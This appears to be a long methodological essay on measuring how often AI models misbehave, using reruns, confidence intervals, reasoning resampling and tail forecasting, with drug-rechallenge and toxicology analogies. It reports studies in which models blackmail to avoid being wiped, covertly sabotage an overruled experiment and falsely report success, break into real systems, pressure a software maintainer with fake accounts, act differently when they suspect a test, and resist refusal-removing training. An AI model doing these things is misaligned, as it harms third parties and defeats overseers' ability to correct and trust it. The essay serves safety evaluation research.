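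Anderson and Borlak (2011), in *Correlation versus Causation*, found much the same in 226 reports of liver problems that the German regulator had received about the painkiller flupirtine. They counted only 15 reports that mentioned a rechallenge, although a table in the same paper has 23. Of the 14 patients whose outcome was known, 13 had got worse again. Few of the rechallenges were planned, and most of the patients had taken the tablets again without medical supervision.

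The published ratio of 182 relapses to 8 uneventful rechallenges does not show that a suspected drug is the cause 96% of the time, because Wolfe and colleagues included a case only if its author held a drug responsible. A doctor who restarted the drug, saw no relapse and went looking for another cause would have had no drug-induced pancreatitis to write up. Even if only half of all rechallenges led to a relapse, the same ratio would appear if doctors were about 23 times as likely to publish a relapse as an uneventful rechallenge. If 80% led to a relapse, doctors would need to be only about six times as likely to publish one. The flupirtine reports probably have a similar bias, because a patient who takes the tablets again without trouble has little reason to tell anyone.

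Some of the relapses may also have had other causes, since about half of the patients had a condition or risk factor for pancreatitis. Four statins (cholesterol-lowering drugs) are in the review's highest class of evidence, which requires a positive rechallenge and the exclusion of alcohol, gallstones, high blood fats and other drugs as causes. Yet Wolfe and colleagues themselves cite pooled cohort and case-control studies that refuted a link between statins and pancreatitis. Their system also doesn't count negative rechallenges, so a drug keeps its class even if later patients take it again and stay well.

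Rechallenge is most useful when either of two drugs could have caused the harm. In one of the flupirtine reports, a 32-year-old man's level of a liver enzyme had risen to four times the upper limit of normal. His doctors stopped flupirtine and another drug, pregabalin. Six days later he took pregabalin again, and the enzyme rose to 28 times the limit. Anderson and Borlak therefore considered flupirtine an unlikely cause in his case, but the evidence came from a second, much worse reaction.

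An investigator with a full log of an AI failure can run such a test hundreds of times. Each run starts from the same state, so nothing carries over from one to the next. The investigator can also fix the number of runs in advance and count them all, which avoids the selection that makes the drug figures hard to interpret. The count should exclude the run that first drew attention, because someone picked it for having failed.

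Repeated runs can show how common a failure is, which a reader can't learn from one dramatic transcript. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models. AISI asked Anthropic's model Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and deliberately gave it access to the real internet. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.

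### What a count of reruns can show

Suppose an investigator reruns a context 20 times and the model fails 19 times. The observed rate is 95%, but the true within-context rate could be quite a bit lower. The usual 95% interval is *p̂* ± 1.96 × √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*), where *p̂* is the observed share and *n* is the number of runs. It works badly here because it gives a range of 85% to 105%, and a rate can't exceed 100%. For no failures in 20 runs, it gives a range of 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that the model never fails in this context.

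The Wilson interval avoids both problems. It contains every true rate *p* within 1.96 standard errors of the observed share *p̂*, where the standard error over *n* runs is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For example, if the true rate were 76.4%, the standard error over 20 runs would be about 9.5 percentage points. Adding 1.96 times that, or 18.6 points, to 76.4% just reaches the observed 95%. Lower rates fall short of 95%, so 76.4% is the lower end of the interval.

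| Result | Usual 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 19 of 20 | 85% to 105% | 76% to 99% |
| 0 of 20 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 16% |
| 9 of 43 (Mythos 5) | 9% to 33% | 11% to 35% |
| 0 of 200 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 1.9% |
| 182 of 190 (pancreatitis) | 93% to 99% | 92% to 98% |

The pancreatitis figure has the second-narrowest Wilson interval in the table, but it is probably the least trustworthy, because the interval accounts for chance but not for unpublished cases.

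A few reruns without a failure are weak evidence that the original failure was a fluke. If a model fails in 10% of runs, there is a 59% chance that five reruns will show no failures, and a 12% chance that even 20 will show none.

The rule of three is a quick way to interpret a long series of runs without any failures. After *n* clean runs, one can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 3/*n*. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 200 clean runs, the limit is 1.5%. The Wilson limit of 1.9% is a little higher because a two-sided interval allows half of its 5% error at the lower end.

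A limit of 1.5% may still be too high to be reassuring. If that context came up 10,000 times a day in customers' use, a failure rate at the limit would mean 150 failures a day. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, an investigator would need 30,000 runs without a failure. Few drug trials are that large, but 30,000 short runs of a model may be affordable.

### Many reruns of one context

Fifty reruns of one context count as 50 observations if the claim is about that context, but they are more like repeated measurements of one patient if the claim is about how the model behaves in a whole class of situations.

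The formula for runs of the same model also works for reruns of the same context, where *m* is the number of reruns per context and *ρ* is the correlation between two of them. Statisticians call *ρ* the intraclass correlation and the formula's denominator, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, the design effect. With 20 contexts, 50 reruns of each and a *ρ* of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.5 = 25.5, so the 1,000 runs carry as much information as about 39 independent ones. If 300 of the runs failed, the margin of error on the 30% failure rate would be about 14 percentage points, compared with about three if the runs were independent.

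The table shows what happens if the investigator divides the same 1,000 runs differently.

| Contexts | Reruns of each | Design effect | Equivalent independent runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 500.5 | 2 |
| 20 | 50 | 25.5 | 39 |
| 100 | 10 | 5.5 | 182 |
| 500 | 2 | 1.5 | 667 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |

With 20 contexts and a *ρ* of 0.5, rerunning can never provide more information than 40 independent runs. Ten reruns of each context are equivalent to about 36 independent runs and fifty to about 39, so most of the money spent on the extra 40 reruns per context would be wasted.

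A correlation of 0.5 is realistic for AI agents. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, gave agents questions that required web searches and several steps of reasoning, usually 64 times each. The intraclass correlation ranged from 0.30 to 0.77, depending on the model and the difficulty of the questions. It was lowest for GPT-4o on the hardest set, where the model was right 6.6% of the time and about 70% of the variation came from chance differences between attempts at the same question. These figures are for right and wrong answers, and harmful behaviour may cluster more tightly if it depends on a trigger that only some contexts contain.

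Mustahsan and colleagues also work out how to divide a fixed number of runs between questions and repeated attempts. The variance of the estimated rate is *σ*<sub>b</sub>²/*n* + *σ*<sub>w</sub>²/(*nT*), where *n* is now the number of questions, *T* the number of attempts at each, *σ*<sub>b</sub>² the variance between questions and *σ*<sub>w</sub>² the variance within them. Because the total number of runs, *nT*, is fixed, the division affects only the first term, which shrinks as *n* grows. In their example, 100 questions with four attempts each give a standard error 68% lower than ten questions with 40 attempts each. That example assumes a higher correlation than any they measured, but with a correlation of 0.5 the reduction is still 65%.

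Their paper also includes a simpler formula for the standard error that divides by the total number of runs, as if they were all independent. Using it would repeat the mistake described above, so anyone who borrows from the paper should use the two-term version.

For someone with a single striking transcript, a sensible plan is to rerun the original context perhaps 20 to 50 times to learn whether the failure recurs. Any further runs are better used on different contexts of the same kind.

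### Restarting in the middle of the reasoning

A rerun can start partway through a model's reasoning. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. An investigator can keep the first part and let the model write the rest again. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) used this method to find out whether the reasons a model gives for an action lead to it.

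One study used a fictional scenario in which an AI email assistant learns that an executive is about to have it wiped and that he is having an affair. Some models respond with blackmail, and their reasoning sometimes includes sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". A reader of one such transcript would probably conclude that the model blackmailed the executive to survive.

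The experiment used four reasoning models whose weights anyone can download: two Qwen models, a Nemotron model and DeepSeek-R1. For each model, the researchers collected 20 chains of thought that had ended in blackmail. At each sentence in a chain, they kept everything before it and had the model write the rest 100 times. Another language model sorted the endings into six kinds: explicit blackmail, veiled threats, whistleblowing, deception, a professional appeal and acceptance.

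If a sentence matters, the endings should change when the model writes something with a different meaning in its place. The researchers measured the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities and is zero when they are the same:

importance(*S*) = *D*<sub>KL</sub>[ *p*(ending, with a different sentence in place of *S*) ‖ *p*(ending, with *S*) ]

This measure has a weakness, because a model may repeat a removed idea a few sentences later. The researchers therefore kept resampling whenever the idea came back, and they call the number of interventions it took to get rid of it the sentence's resilience. They then recalculated importance using only the runs in which the idea never returned.

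Sentences about self-preservation had the lowest resilience in all four models and disappeared after about one to four interventions. Removing them barely changed the endings, with a divergence of roughly 0.001 to 0.003. With two equally likely endings, 0.003 would be a shift of about four percentage points. Sentences that set out a plan, such as one proposing an email that threatened to expose the affair, had larger effects. This difference appeared only in the stricter measure, and all kinds of sentence looked about equally important in the simpler one.

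Macar and colleagues suggest that the sentences about survival are mostly rationalisation after the fact. They say this null finding is not definitive, because the text may not match what happens inside the model. The finding is also limited because removing a sentence about survival leaves the emails about the planned wipe in the context, and the model can react to those emails without writing about survival. The experiment is good evidence that the sentences had little effect, but it did not test the effect of the threat itself.

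A second experiment in the same paper gives reason for caution when editing transcripts, because the effect of an inserted sentence depended on how it was produced. The researchers inserted sentences that might discourage blackmail, for example by expressing doubt or mentioning the consequences. They wrote some by hand and took others from another model or from a different run of the same model. For a fourth kind, they had the model itself write many possible continuations at that point in the transcript and picked one with the desired meaning. The first three kinds hardly changed how often the models blackmailed anyone. The fourth had much larger effects, and some of these insertions eliminated blackmail completely.

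The immediate effect on the model's plan differed less. Sentences written by hand changed the plan in 65% of the blackmail cases and the model's own sentences in 67%, so the advantage of the model's own sentences seems to be mainly that the change lasts. Inserted text that does not fit a model's reasoning often has no effect or only a brief one. If an investigator pastes in a sentence, sees no change and rules out that cause, the test may have shown only that the model disregards text it did not write.

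Reruns can also reveal an influence that the transcript never mentions. The researchers gave a smaller DeepSeek model multiple-choice questions, sometimes with a hint that a professor favoured a certain wrong answer. They found 40 questions on which the hint made that answer at least ten percentage points more likely, and for each they chose one chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied the opening sentences of that reasoning into a prompt without the hint and had the model finish it 100 times. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The rise was usually gradual, which suggests that the hint biased many small steps and that no single sentence contained a lie a reader could catch.

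They found something similar in hiring decisions. They asked Qwen3-8B whether to interview applicants for an IT job, and changed only the name on each résumé to suggest a different sex and ethnicity. On average, differences in the kinds of sentences that appeared in the reasoning accounted for 77.5% of the gap between Black women and white men, although the result was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés. For example, remarks that a candidate was overqualified made a rejection more likely. A single rejection that cites overqualification looks reasonable, and the bias is visible only over hundreds of runs.

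The method takes a lot of compute. A chain of thought with 50 sentences needs 5,000 continuations, and 80 such chains need 400,000. The blackmail results come from only one scenario, and Macar and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept.

### When the original conditions are gone

All of this depends on having the log, and even a company that keeps its logs may fail to find the right one. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that search missed a set of transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth incident among them, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.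 Outsiders usually have no logs to search, as in the matplotlib case.

The outside world may also have changed since the failure. An agent that read a web page in July may find a different page in November, and an agent that deleted a database cannot delete it again unless someone has restored it. If the failure harmed a real person, rerunning the agent with working tools would raise the same ethical objections as a drug rechallenge, in which a patient is given the suspected drug again.

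AISI had this problem with the most serious of the nine Mythos 5 runs, in which the model submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to approve it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues could not repeat this with real people, so they restarted the task in a simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). During long tasks, the software has the model summarise its work from time to time and continue from the summary. The researchers produced such summaries for points just before key events and let the model continue, for up to 50 turns in the main experiment. A simulator without internet access returned invented but realistic responses to the model's commands, based on the original transcripts.

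These reruns harmed nobody, but they were no longer exact copies. The model started from a summary instead of the full history, and the simulator might have answered differently from the real websites. The researchers also added facts to the summaries to see which would stop the attack, and in one example Mythos 5 commented on contradictions between the statements it was given. Given what Macar and colleagues found about text written by hand, a small effect from an added fact is hard to interpret, because the fact may not have mattered to the model or the model may not have believed it.

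Sometimes the model version is no longer available. Ms A's ChatGPT account moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5 without any action on her part, and once a company withdraws a version, outsiders can't rerun it. Testing the successor is a different experiment, especially if the developer has trained it on the published failure. Models with downloadable weights avoid this problem, but a study that uses them may still depend on a hosted service. Macar and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to sort the blackmail endings, so a team that repeats the study years from now may have to use another model for the sorting.

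A rerun with the same version and context may not reproduce the same text. A user can often switch off random sampling, so that the software always picks the most probable token, but the output can still vary. Servers process requests in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order in which the hardware adds rounded numbers, which very slightly changes the probabilities. If two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one is picked, and the rest of the text then develops differently. This makes it harder to reproduce an exact transcript, but it hardly matters to an investigator who counts failures over many runs.

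Agents add other kinds of variation. Mustahsan and colleagues list slow or unstable outside services, request limits, tool errors, automatic retries and inconsistent scoring. They gave each attempt 120 seconds and counted a timeout as a wrong answer, so a slow server could make a model look less able. In a safety test, the same time limit could make a model look safer, because a run that timed out before the agent deleted the files would count as harmless.

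### Models that recognise a test

In a well-designed drug rechallenge, the patient receives the drug and a placebo at different times without knowing which is which. This blinding matters because people who expect to feel sick often do. The equivalent for a model is a rerun that it cannot distinguish from ordinary use, which is difficult to achieve with current models.

According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Järviniemi and colleagues had already left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of their reruns of the Mythos 5 incident because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. They also think that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 may have behaved better partly because it was more aware that it might be in a test.

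These rates do not show how much awareness of a test changes what a model does. cheema (2026) makes this criticism of Anthropic's figures for Mythos 5.2 in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. In 43% of audit transcripts, evidence from inside the model connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But Anthropic said little or nothing about whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much.

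A simple check is to tell the model that it is in a test and see whether its behaviour changes. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tried this on a task that tempts models to cheat, adding a line to tell them that the environment was "part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour". With this line, the share of runs in which Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated fell from 34% to 7%, while the share for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The author did the work in a couple of days with a single environment and calls the results very tentative, but the drop for Fable 5.2 is hard to dismiss.

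*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) reports a result from OpenAI that seems to contradict this. All six models tested did worse in safety evaluations than in similar situations from real use. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for shifted its performance, in opposite directions depending on whether the description was correct.

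The two findings may be compatible. In the added line, peralice told the model that it was in a benchmark that measured behaviour, which is a strong hint about the purpose. If a model's behaviour depends on what it thinks is being tested, it may behave better than usual when it suspects a test of honesty and worse when it suspects a test of hacking skill. We then couldn't assume that failure rates from reruns are always too low.

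An investigator can add a line like peralice's to half of the reruns and compare the failure rates. If the rates differ, the failure rate in reruns is a poor guide to ordinary use. If they do not, the result is reassuring only if the model did not already suspect a test in the reruns without the line. When a model suspects a test 96% of the time, the extra line adds little, and the investigator would have to make the context more realistic.

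Blinding can also fail in the other direction, when a model mistakes a real situation for a test. During the original AISI incident, Mythos 5 wrongly stated that the real people it was attacking were simulated. In the four incidents that Anthropic reviewed, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. The organisations it broke into were real, just as a patient who mistakes a drug for a placebo still gets the side effects. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence, even when the model reasons that nothing is real.

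## Correcting for a failure found by search

Reruns show how often a failure recurs in the context where someone found it, but not how hard it was to find that context. Someone who sets out to make a model fail chooses the contexts, often stops once the model fails, and publishes the most striking transcript. Readers usually do not know how many attempts that person made, just as regulators do not know how many people took a drug.

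Stopping after a success distorts the estimated failure rate even if the searcher reports the number of attempts. Suppose a model fails in 1% of attempts, and many searchers each try until the first failure and then report one divided by their number of attempts. A few find a failure on the first or second attempt and report 100% or 50%, which raises the average reported rate to about 4.7%. Fixing the number of attempts in advance would avoid this bias, but searchers seldom do this, because a skilled searcher uses each attempt to improve the next.

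### Scenarios built to find misbehaving agents

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) describe a search of this kind in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. They thought of situations in which an AI agent could plausibly do serious harm and wrote them up as simulated workplaces. They ran these simulations with Petri, an automated auditor in which one language model plays the people around the agent under test. After reading the transcripts, they revised the scenarios and presented the most compelling cases.

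In one scenario, the agent works on a fictional research project at an AI company, where the project lead has overruled its objection to a training experiment. In the featured transcript, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment, reported that all had gone well, and admitted the sabotage only when the lead asked direct questions.

Lynch and colleagues then ran the scenario 20 times with each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened without authority in 19 of its 20 runs and hid the intervention in 11. Kimi K2.6 hid one intervention. The other ten models hid none in 200 runs, although each openly blocked or changed the experiment in 2 to 13 of its 20 runs.

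This is good evidence that the sabotage by Gemini 3.1 Pro was more than a fluke, but much weaker evidence that the other models are safer. The team had developed the scenario mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and warns that the scenarios often include details tailored to the models used to develop them. A low rate for another model may mean only that nobody found a version of the scenario that would make it fail in the same way. Lynch and colleagues also say that 20 runs are "not enough to rank models by rate". The 200 clean runs are 20 for each of ten models, so a true rate of up to about 16% remains plausible for any one of them.

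The team also chose its main case studies from runs in which the model's output contained no suggestion that it might be in a test. Gemini 3.1 Pro's output contained that suggestion in 12 of 20 runs, so the featured transcript comes from the minority without it. The choice may not matter much here, because covert sabotage was about as common in runs with the suggestion (seven of 12) as in runs without it (four of eight).

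The model a scenario is developed against does not always fail most often. In a second scenario, a company founder wants an agent's help to hide a payment to himself. Much of the development was against Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, but Opus 4.5 tampered with company records in only two of 20 runs, while DeepSeek V4 did so in all 20. DeepSeek was not the main target, so tailoring is a poor explanation for its high rate. In that respect, the DeepSeek result is stronger than the Gemini one.

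A third scenario shows how easily a transcript and a rate can describe different things. An agent believes that its employer is misreporting a safety result, and in the featured transcript Opus 4.5 coaches a hesitant employee to raise the matter with outsiders. In the later count, Opus 4.5 has no hits in 20 runs, but that count covers only leaks by the model itself, because the team had no reliable automatic way to score coaching. The count also uses a revised scenario. Earlier versions, with a more active human go-between, had led Opus 4.5 to leak more often. Quoting the transcript and the zero together would therefore combine two contexts and two definitions of failure.

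Comparisons within one model are less vulnerable to this kind of selection. In their fourth study, Lynch and colleagues asked models to label transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds. The correct label was always "non-compliant". Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of 90 calls when told that developers would use the correct label to train such refusals away, compared with 16.7% when told that they would use the opposite label for this. The team had picked 18 transcripts about matters that Claude models often treat as morally important, so a comparison with other companies' models would be unfair. But both conditions used the same transcripts, so the choice of transcripts cannot by itself produce the gap, though it could make the gap larger than it would be on other subjects.

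### A search through 10,000 contexts

An invented example shows how one search can produce many different failure rates. A searcher has an automated auditor write 10,000 contexts and runs the model once in each. Unknown to her, the model fails 0.1% of the time in 9,900 of them and 20% of the time in the other 100, the "fragile" contexts.

She should expect about 10 failures from the ordinary contexts and 20 from the fragile ones, or 30 in all. If she picks one of the 30 at random, the chance that it came from a fragile context is 20/30, or about 67%. On average, the failure she picks will recur in about 13% of reruns (0.67 × 20% + 0.33 × 0.1%), compared with an average failure rate of 0.3% over all 10,000 contexts.

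She is unlikely to pick at random, though. Suppose she reruns each of the 30 failures 20 times and publishes the one that recurs most often. A fragile context fails four times in 20 on average, but among about 20 such contexts, the one that fails most often will probably do so seven or eight times. She would then report a rate of 35% or 40% for a context whose true rate is 20%. A fresh batch of reruns would correct this.

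| Figure she could report | Value | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Contexts that failed on the first run | 0.3% | Everything she tried |
| Recurrence of a failure picked at random | 13% | The failures her search turned up |
| Fresh reruns of a fragile context | 20% | One kind of context |
| Best result after 20 reruns of each failure | 35% to 40% | The luckiest of the fragile contexts |

None of these is the deployment rate, because her 10,000 contexts are not a sample of real use. One in 100 was fragile only because she and her auditor wrote them in that proportion. If one real use in 100,000 resembles a fragile context and the rest resemble her ordinary ones, the deployment rate is almost exactly 0.1%. If one in ten does, the rate is about 2%. If most users bring contexts less likely to trigger the failure than any of hers, the rate could be far below 0.1%.

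The number of attempts is still useful. A reader learns much more from "one failure in about 330 contexts of this kind" than from a transcript alone, and another team can check the result. Without that number, the transcript supports only the claim that the failure can occur and, after fresh reruns, an estimate of how often it occurs in that context.

### Many tries at each request

Tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, usually report an attack success rate, which can hide the number of attempts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that this rate is normally the share of harmful requests that the model ends up answering, however many attacks each one took, and not the share of attacks that work.

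Chouldechova and colleagues analyze a published comparison in which one jailbreak method scored 89% and an older one 31%. The winning method drew 392 responses to each request, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the final judgement. The older method was judged on a single final response. If a response to some request is harmful only 1% of the time, the chance of at least one harmful response in 392 is 1 − 0.99^392, or 98%. They also sent plain harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat without a jailbreak, 50 times each with very random sampling, and got at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in a large earlier study had scored 88% on that model, though with a different judge.

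In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five small models, 10,000 times each. When Llama-3.1-8B always picked the most probable token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

Such figures depend heavily on the software that flags answers as harmful. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would have at least one false alarm after 10,000 samples each. Someone should therefore read the rare flagged answers before they go into a headline.

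A successful search is also weaker evidence of danger if the same search would easily succeed against a model that poses no unusual danger. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works this out for searches that find nothing, and the same reasoning applies to those that succeed. Suppose a procedure brings out harmful behaviour in 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. A success then multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by nine. If the procedure instead works on 85% of acceptable models, a success multiplies those odds by only 1.06.

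The 12 models in the sabotage scenario provide a rough check of this kind. All 12 sometimes intervened openly, so we learn little about any one model from an open intervention. Only two ever hid what they had done, so the 11 covert runs are more informative about Gemini 3.1 Pro, even though the scenario was partly tailored to it.

### Searches that correct for their own bias

A searcher can favour failures and still estimate a rate if she knows exactly how strongly she favoured them. Angell and colleagues do this for a single request by importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, draw samples from the altered version, and give each harmful answer a smaller weight to make up for the alteration:

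estimated rate = (1/*k*) Σ [*p*(*x*<sub>i</sub>)/*q*(*x*<sub>i</sub>)] *h*(*x*<sub>i</sub>)

Here *k* is the number of samples, *p* and *q* are the probabilities that the original and altered models give to answer *x*<sub>i</sub>, and *h* is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples, the method can estimate rates of about one in 10,000.

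The altered model has to fail in the same ways as the original. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* also uses an unsafe version of a model, but mixes it into the original in varying amounts and extrapolates back to the original alone. A reader objected that if the unsafe version always uses one insult, the extrapolation will miss other insults. Even an accurate rate applies only to one wording of the prompt. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rephrasings could change the rate by several orders of magnitude.

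To estimate how likely a failure is, a search over many prompts needs a known starting population. Red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave, usually has none. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) write in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that it therefore finds extreme failures but "forfeits the probabilistic interpretation". They generate prompts from random numbers by a fixed rule, keep the fraction with the worst responses, create variations that do at least as badly, and repeat. If three rounds each keep the worst tenth, and 30% of the last group pass the threshold for a severe failure, the estimated probability is 0.1³ × 0.3, or 0.03%.

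Eshra and colleagues applied this to runaway length and endless repetition in 12 models. Their probabilities refer to an artificial population of prompts, and the rule does not ensure that those prompts resemble what people type. They say the results do not estimate how common the behaviour is in deployment.

### Forecasting from near misses

Most evaluations are far smaller than the deployments they are meant to inform, so they may miss the worst contexts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict those contexts from near misses. They call a query's within-context rate its elicitation probability. Even if no response in the evaluation was harmful, some queries were more likely than others to produce a harmful one, and the highest elicitation probability tends to rise in a regular way as the number of queries grows.

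The method converts each elicitation probability *p* into a score *ψ* = −log(−log *p*), which is higher for more dangerous queries. If *S*(*ψ*) is the share of queries that score above *ψ*, then among the most dangerous queries the relationship is often close to a straight line:

log *S*(*ψ*) = *aψ* + *b*

Jones and colleagues fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores and extend the line. They have some theoretical reason to expect a straight line, because the maximum of many random values often follows a lopsided bell-shaped curve called the Gumbel distribution, whose tail is straight on this scale.

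If the line holds, −log *p* for the worst query shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. In the invented example below, the first two rows come from a test of 1,000 queries. −log *p* falls by a third from the first row to the second, and the forecast applies the same one-third reduction at each later step.

| Number of queries | −log₁₀ *p* for the worst query | Elicitation probability *p* | Basis |
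|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | One in a million | Measured |
| 1,000 | 4 | One in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | 6.5% | Forecast |

A developer who sampled each of the 1,000 queries once would almost certainly have seen no failure. According to the forecast, a million queries would probably include one to which the model responds badly about once in 15 tries.

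Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

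The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because that takes little computation, but a model could give the same information in many other words.

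A second set of tests covered power-seeking, self-preservation and a model's attempts to copy itself elsewhere. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts and measured how often each led Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose the bad answer to multiple-choice questions. The forecasts' average error was 5 percentage points. It rose to 14 points on the questions for which a developer would most want a forecast, those where no prompt in the evaluation had made the bad answer the more likely one.

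Jones and colleagues tested the method only up to a thousandfold increase in scale, and it assumes that evaluation queries come from the same population as deployment queries. That assumption is the obstacle for someone with a single striking transcript, since the ten highest scores must be the highest in a random sample. A context that someone refined over 50 drafts cannot be placed on the line, because nobody knows how many random queries it would take to produce it. Jones and colleagues note that optimisation can find behaviour "too rare to ever come up in practice".

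*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that a forecast can be too low when a small evaluation misses a rare kind of input. In the example of the 10,000 contexts, a random sample of 50 has a 61% chance of including no fragile context. All 50 elicitation probabilities would then be 0.1%, and the forecast would stay at 0.1% for a deployment of any size, although the true figure for the worst contexts is 20%. Something similar seems to happen with real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took ChatGPT users' prompts that a public dataset marks as toxic, and forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models tested.

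One remedy is to change the model. This method repeatedly splits the training inputs into a small "evaluation" and a large "deployment", measures how badly the first predicts the second, and trains the model to reduce that error. It also blocks any change that would raise a risk score, so that the model doesn't become more predictable by becoming worse. In a game where a model must never reveal a password, this cut the squared forecast error on new inputs by a factor of about 60. The technique may help developers before release, but it cannot measure how common a failure is in a model already on the market.

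### The case for searching

Passive reporting starts only after a failure has happened and someone has noticed it. Search can find a failure in a simulation, where it harms nobody. The case for search is strongest when failures are covert. If Gemini 3.1 Pro had sabotaged a real experiment and nobody had asked it direct questions, the project team would have received a reassuring summary and had nothing to report.

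Searching existing transcripts has a similar advantage, because nobody built the contexts to produce a failure and the number of transcripts is known. Anthropic found all four of Claude's break-ins this way.

Rarity is another reason. Schwarzer and Niekum imagine a kind of prompt that occurs once in 100 million prompts and makes a chatbot comply with a request it should refuse. An evaluation of a million prompts would probably miss it, but it would occur about 100 times in a deployment of ten billion. Someone searching for such prompts might find one in an afternoon, and the developer could then try to fix the weakness. Lynch and colleagues say that Anthropic has made substantial progress on the blackmail scenarios that their previous search produced.

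A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because the searcher may have looked in the wrong places. One check is to plant failures and see how many the search finds. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an automated red-teaming agent found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a human still had to review many transcripts.

Software testers who feed a program random inputs can use the Good–Turing estimate to judge how likely the next input is to reveal a new kind of behaviour. The chance is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of inputs so far. If five kinds have each appeared exactly once in 10,000 inputs, the estimate is 0.05%. *STADS* (2018) shows that when testing has found no error, this figure is also an upper limit on the chance that the next input will expose one. The limit applies only to inputs the random generator can produce.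 The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that the space of possible inputs to an AI system may be too large to search thoroughly, and favours methods that estimate the risk without needing to find a failing input.

### Hazard and risk

Toxicologists also test under conditions that consumers rarely meet. Suppose a food additive causes cancer in one rat in 10,000 at the dose people consume. In a group of 50 rats, the chance of seeing at least one such cancer is about 0.5%. Toxicologists therefore give some groups far larger doses, which should make any real effect common enough to detect.

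A positive result identifies a hazard, which is a harm the substance can cause under some conditions. Risk is the probability of that harm in actual use, and estimating it also requires knowing how the effect changes with the dose and what doses people receive. The distinction mattered for saccharin, which caused bladder tumours in rats at high doses. American products containing it carried a cancer warning for more than two decades. Later research traced the tumours to features of rat urine that humans do not share, and in 2000 the US government removed saccharin from its list of suspected carcinogens.

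The sabotage scenario resembles a high-dose study, since it shows what Gemini 3.1 Pro can do in a situation developed partly to bring the behaviour out. But a toxicologist normally chooses the doses and the number of animals in advance, and also reports the groups without tumours. A toxicologist can also halve the dose of saccharin and still be testing the same substance, whereas a milder version of a scenario is a different context, and nobody has a scale for measuring how much milder it is.

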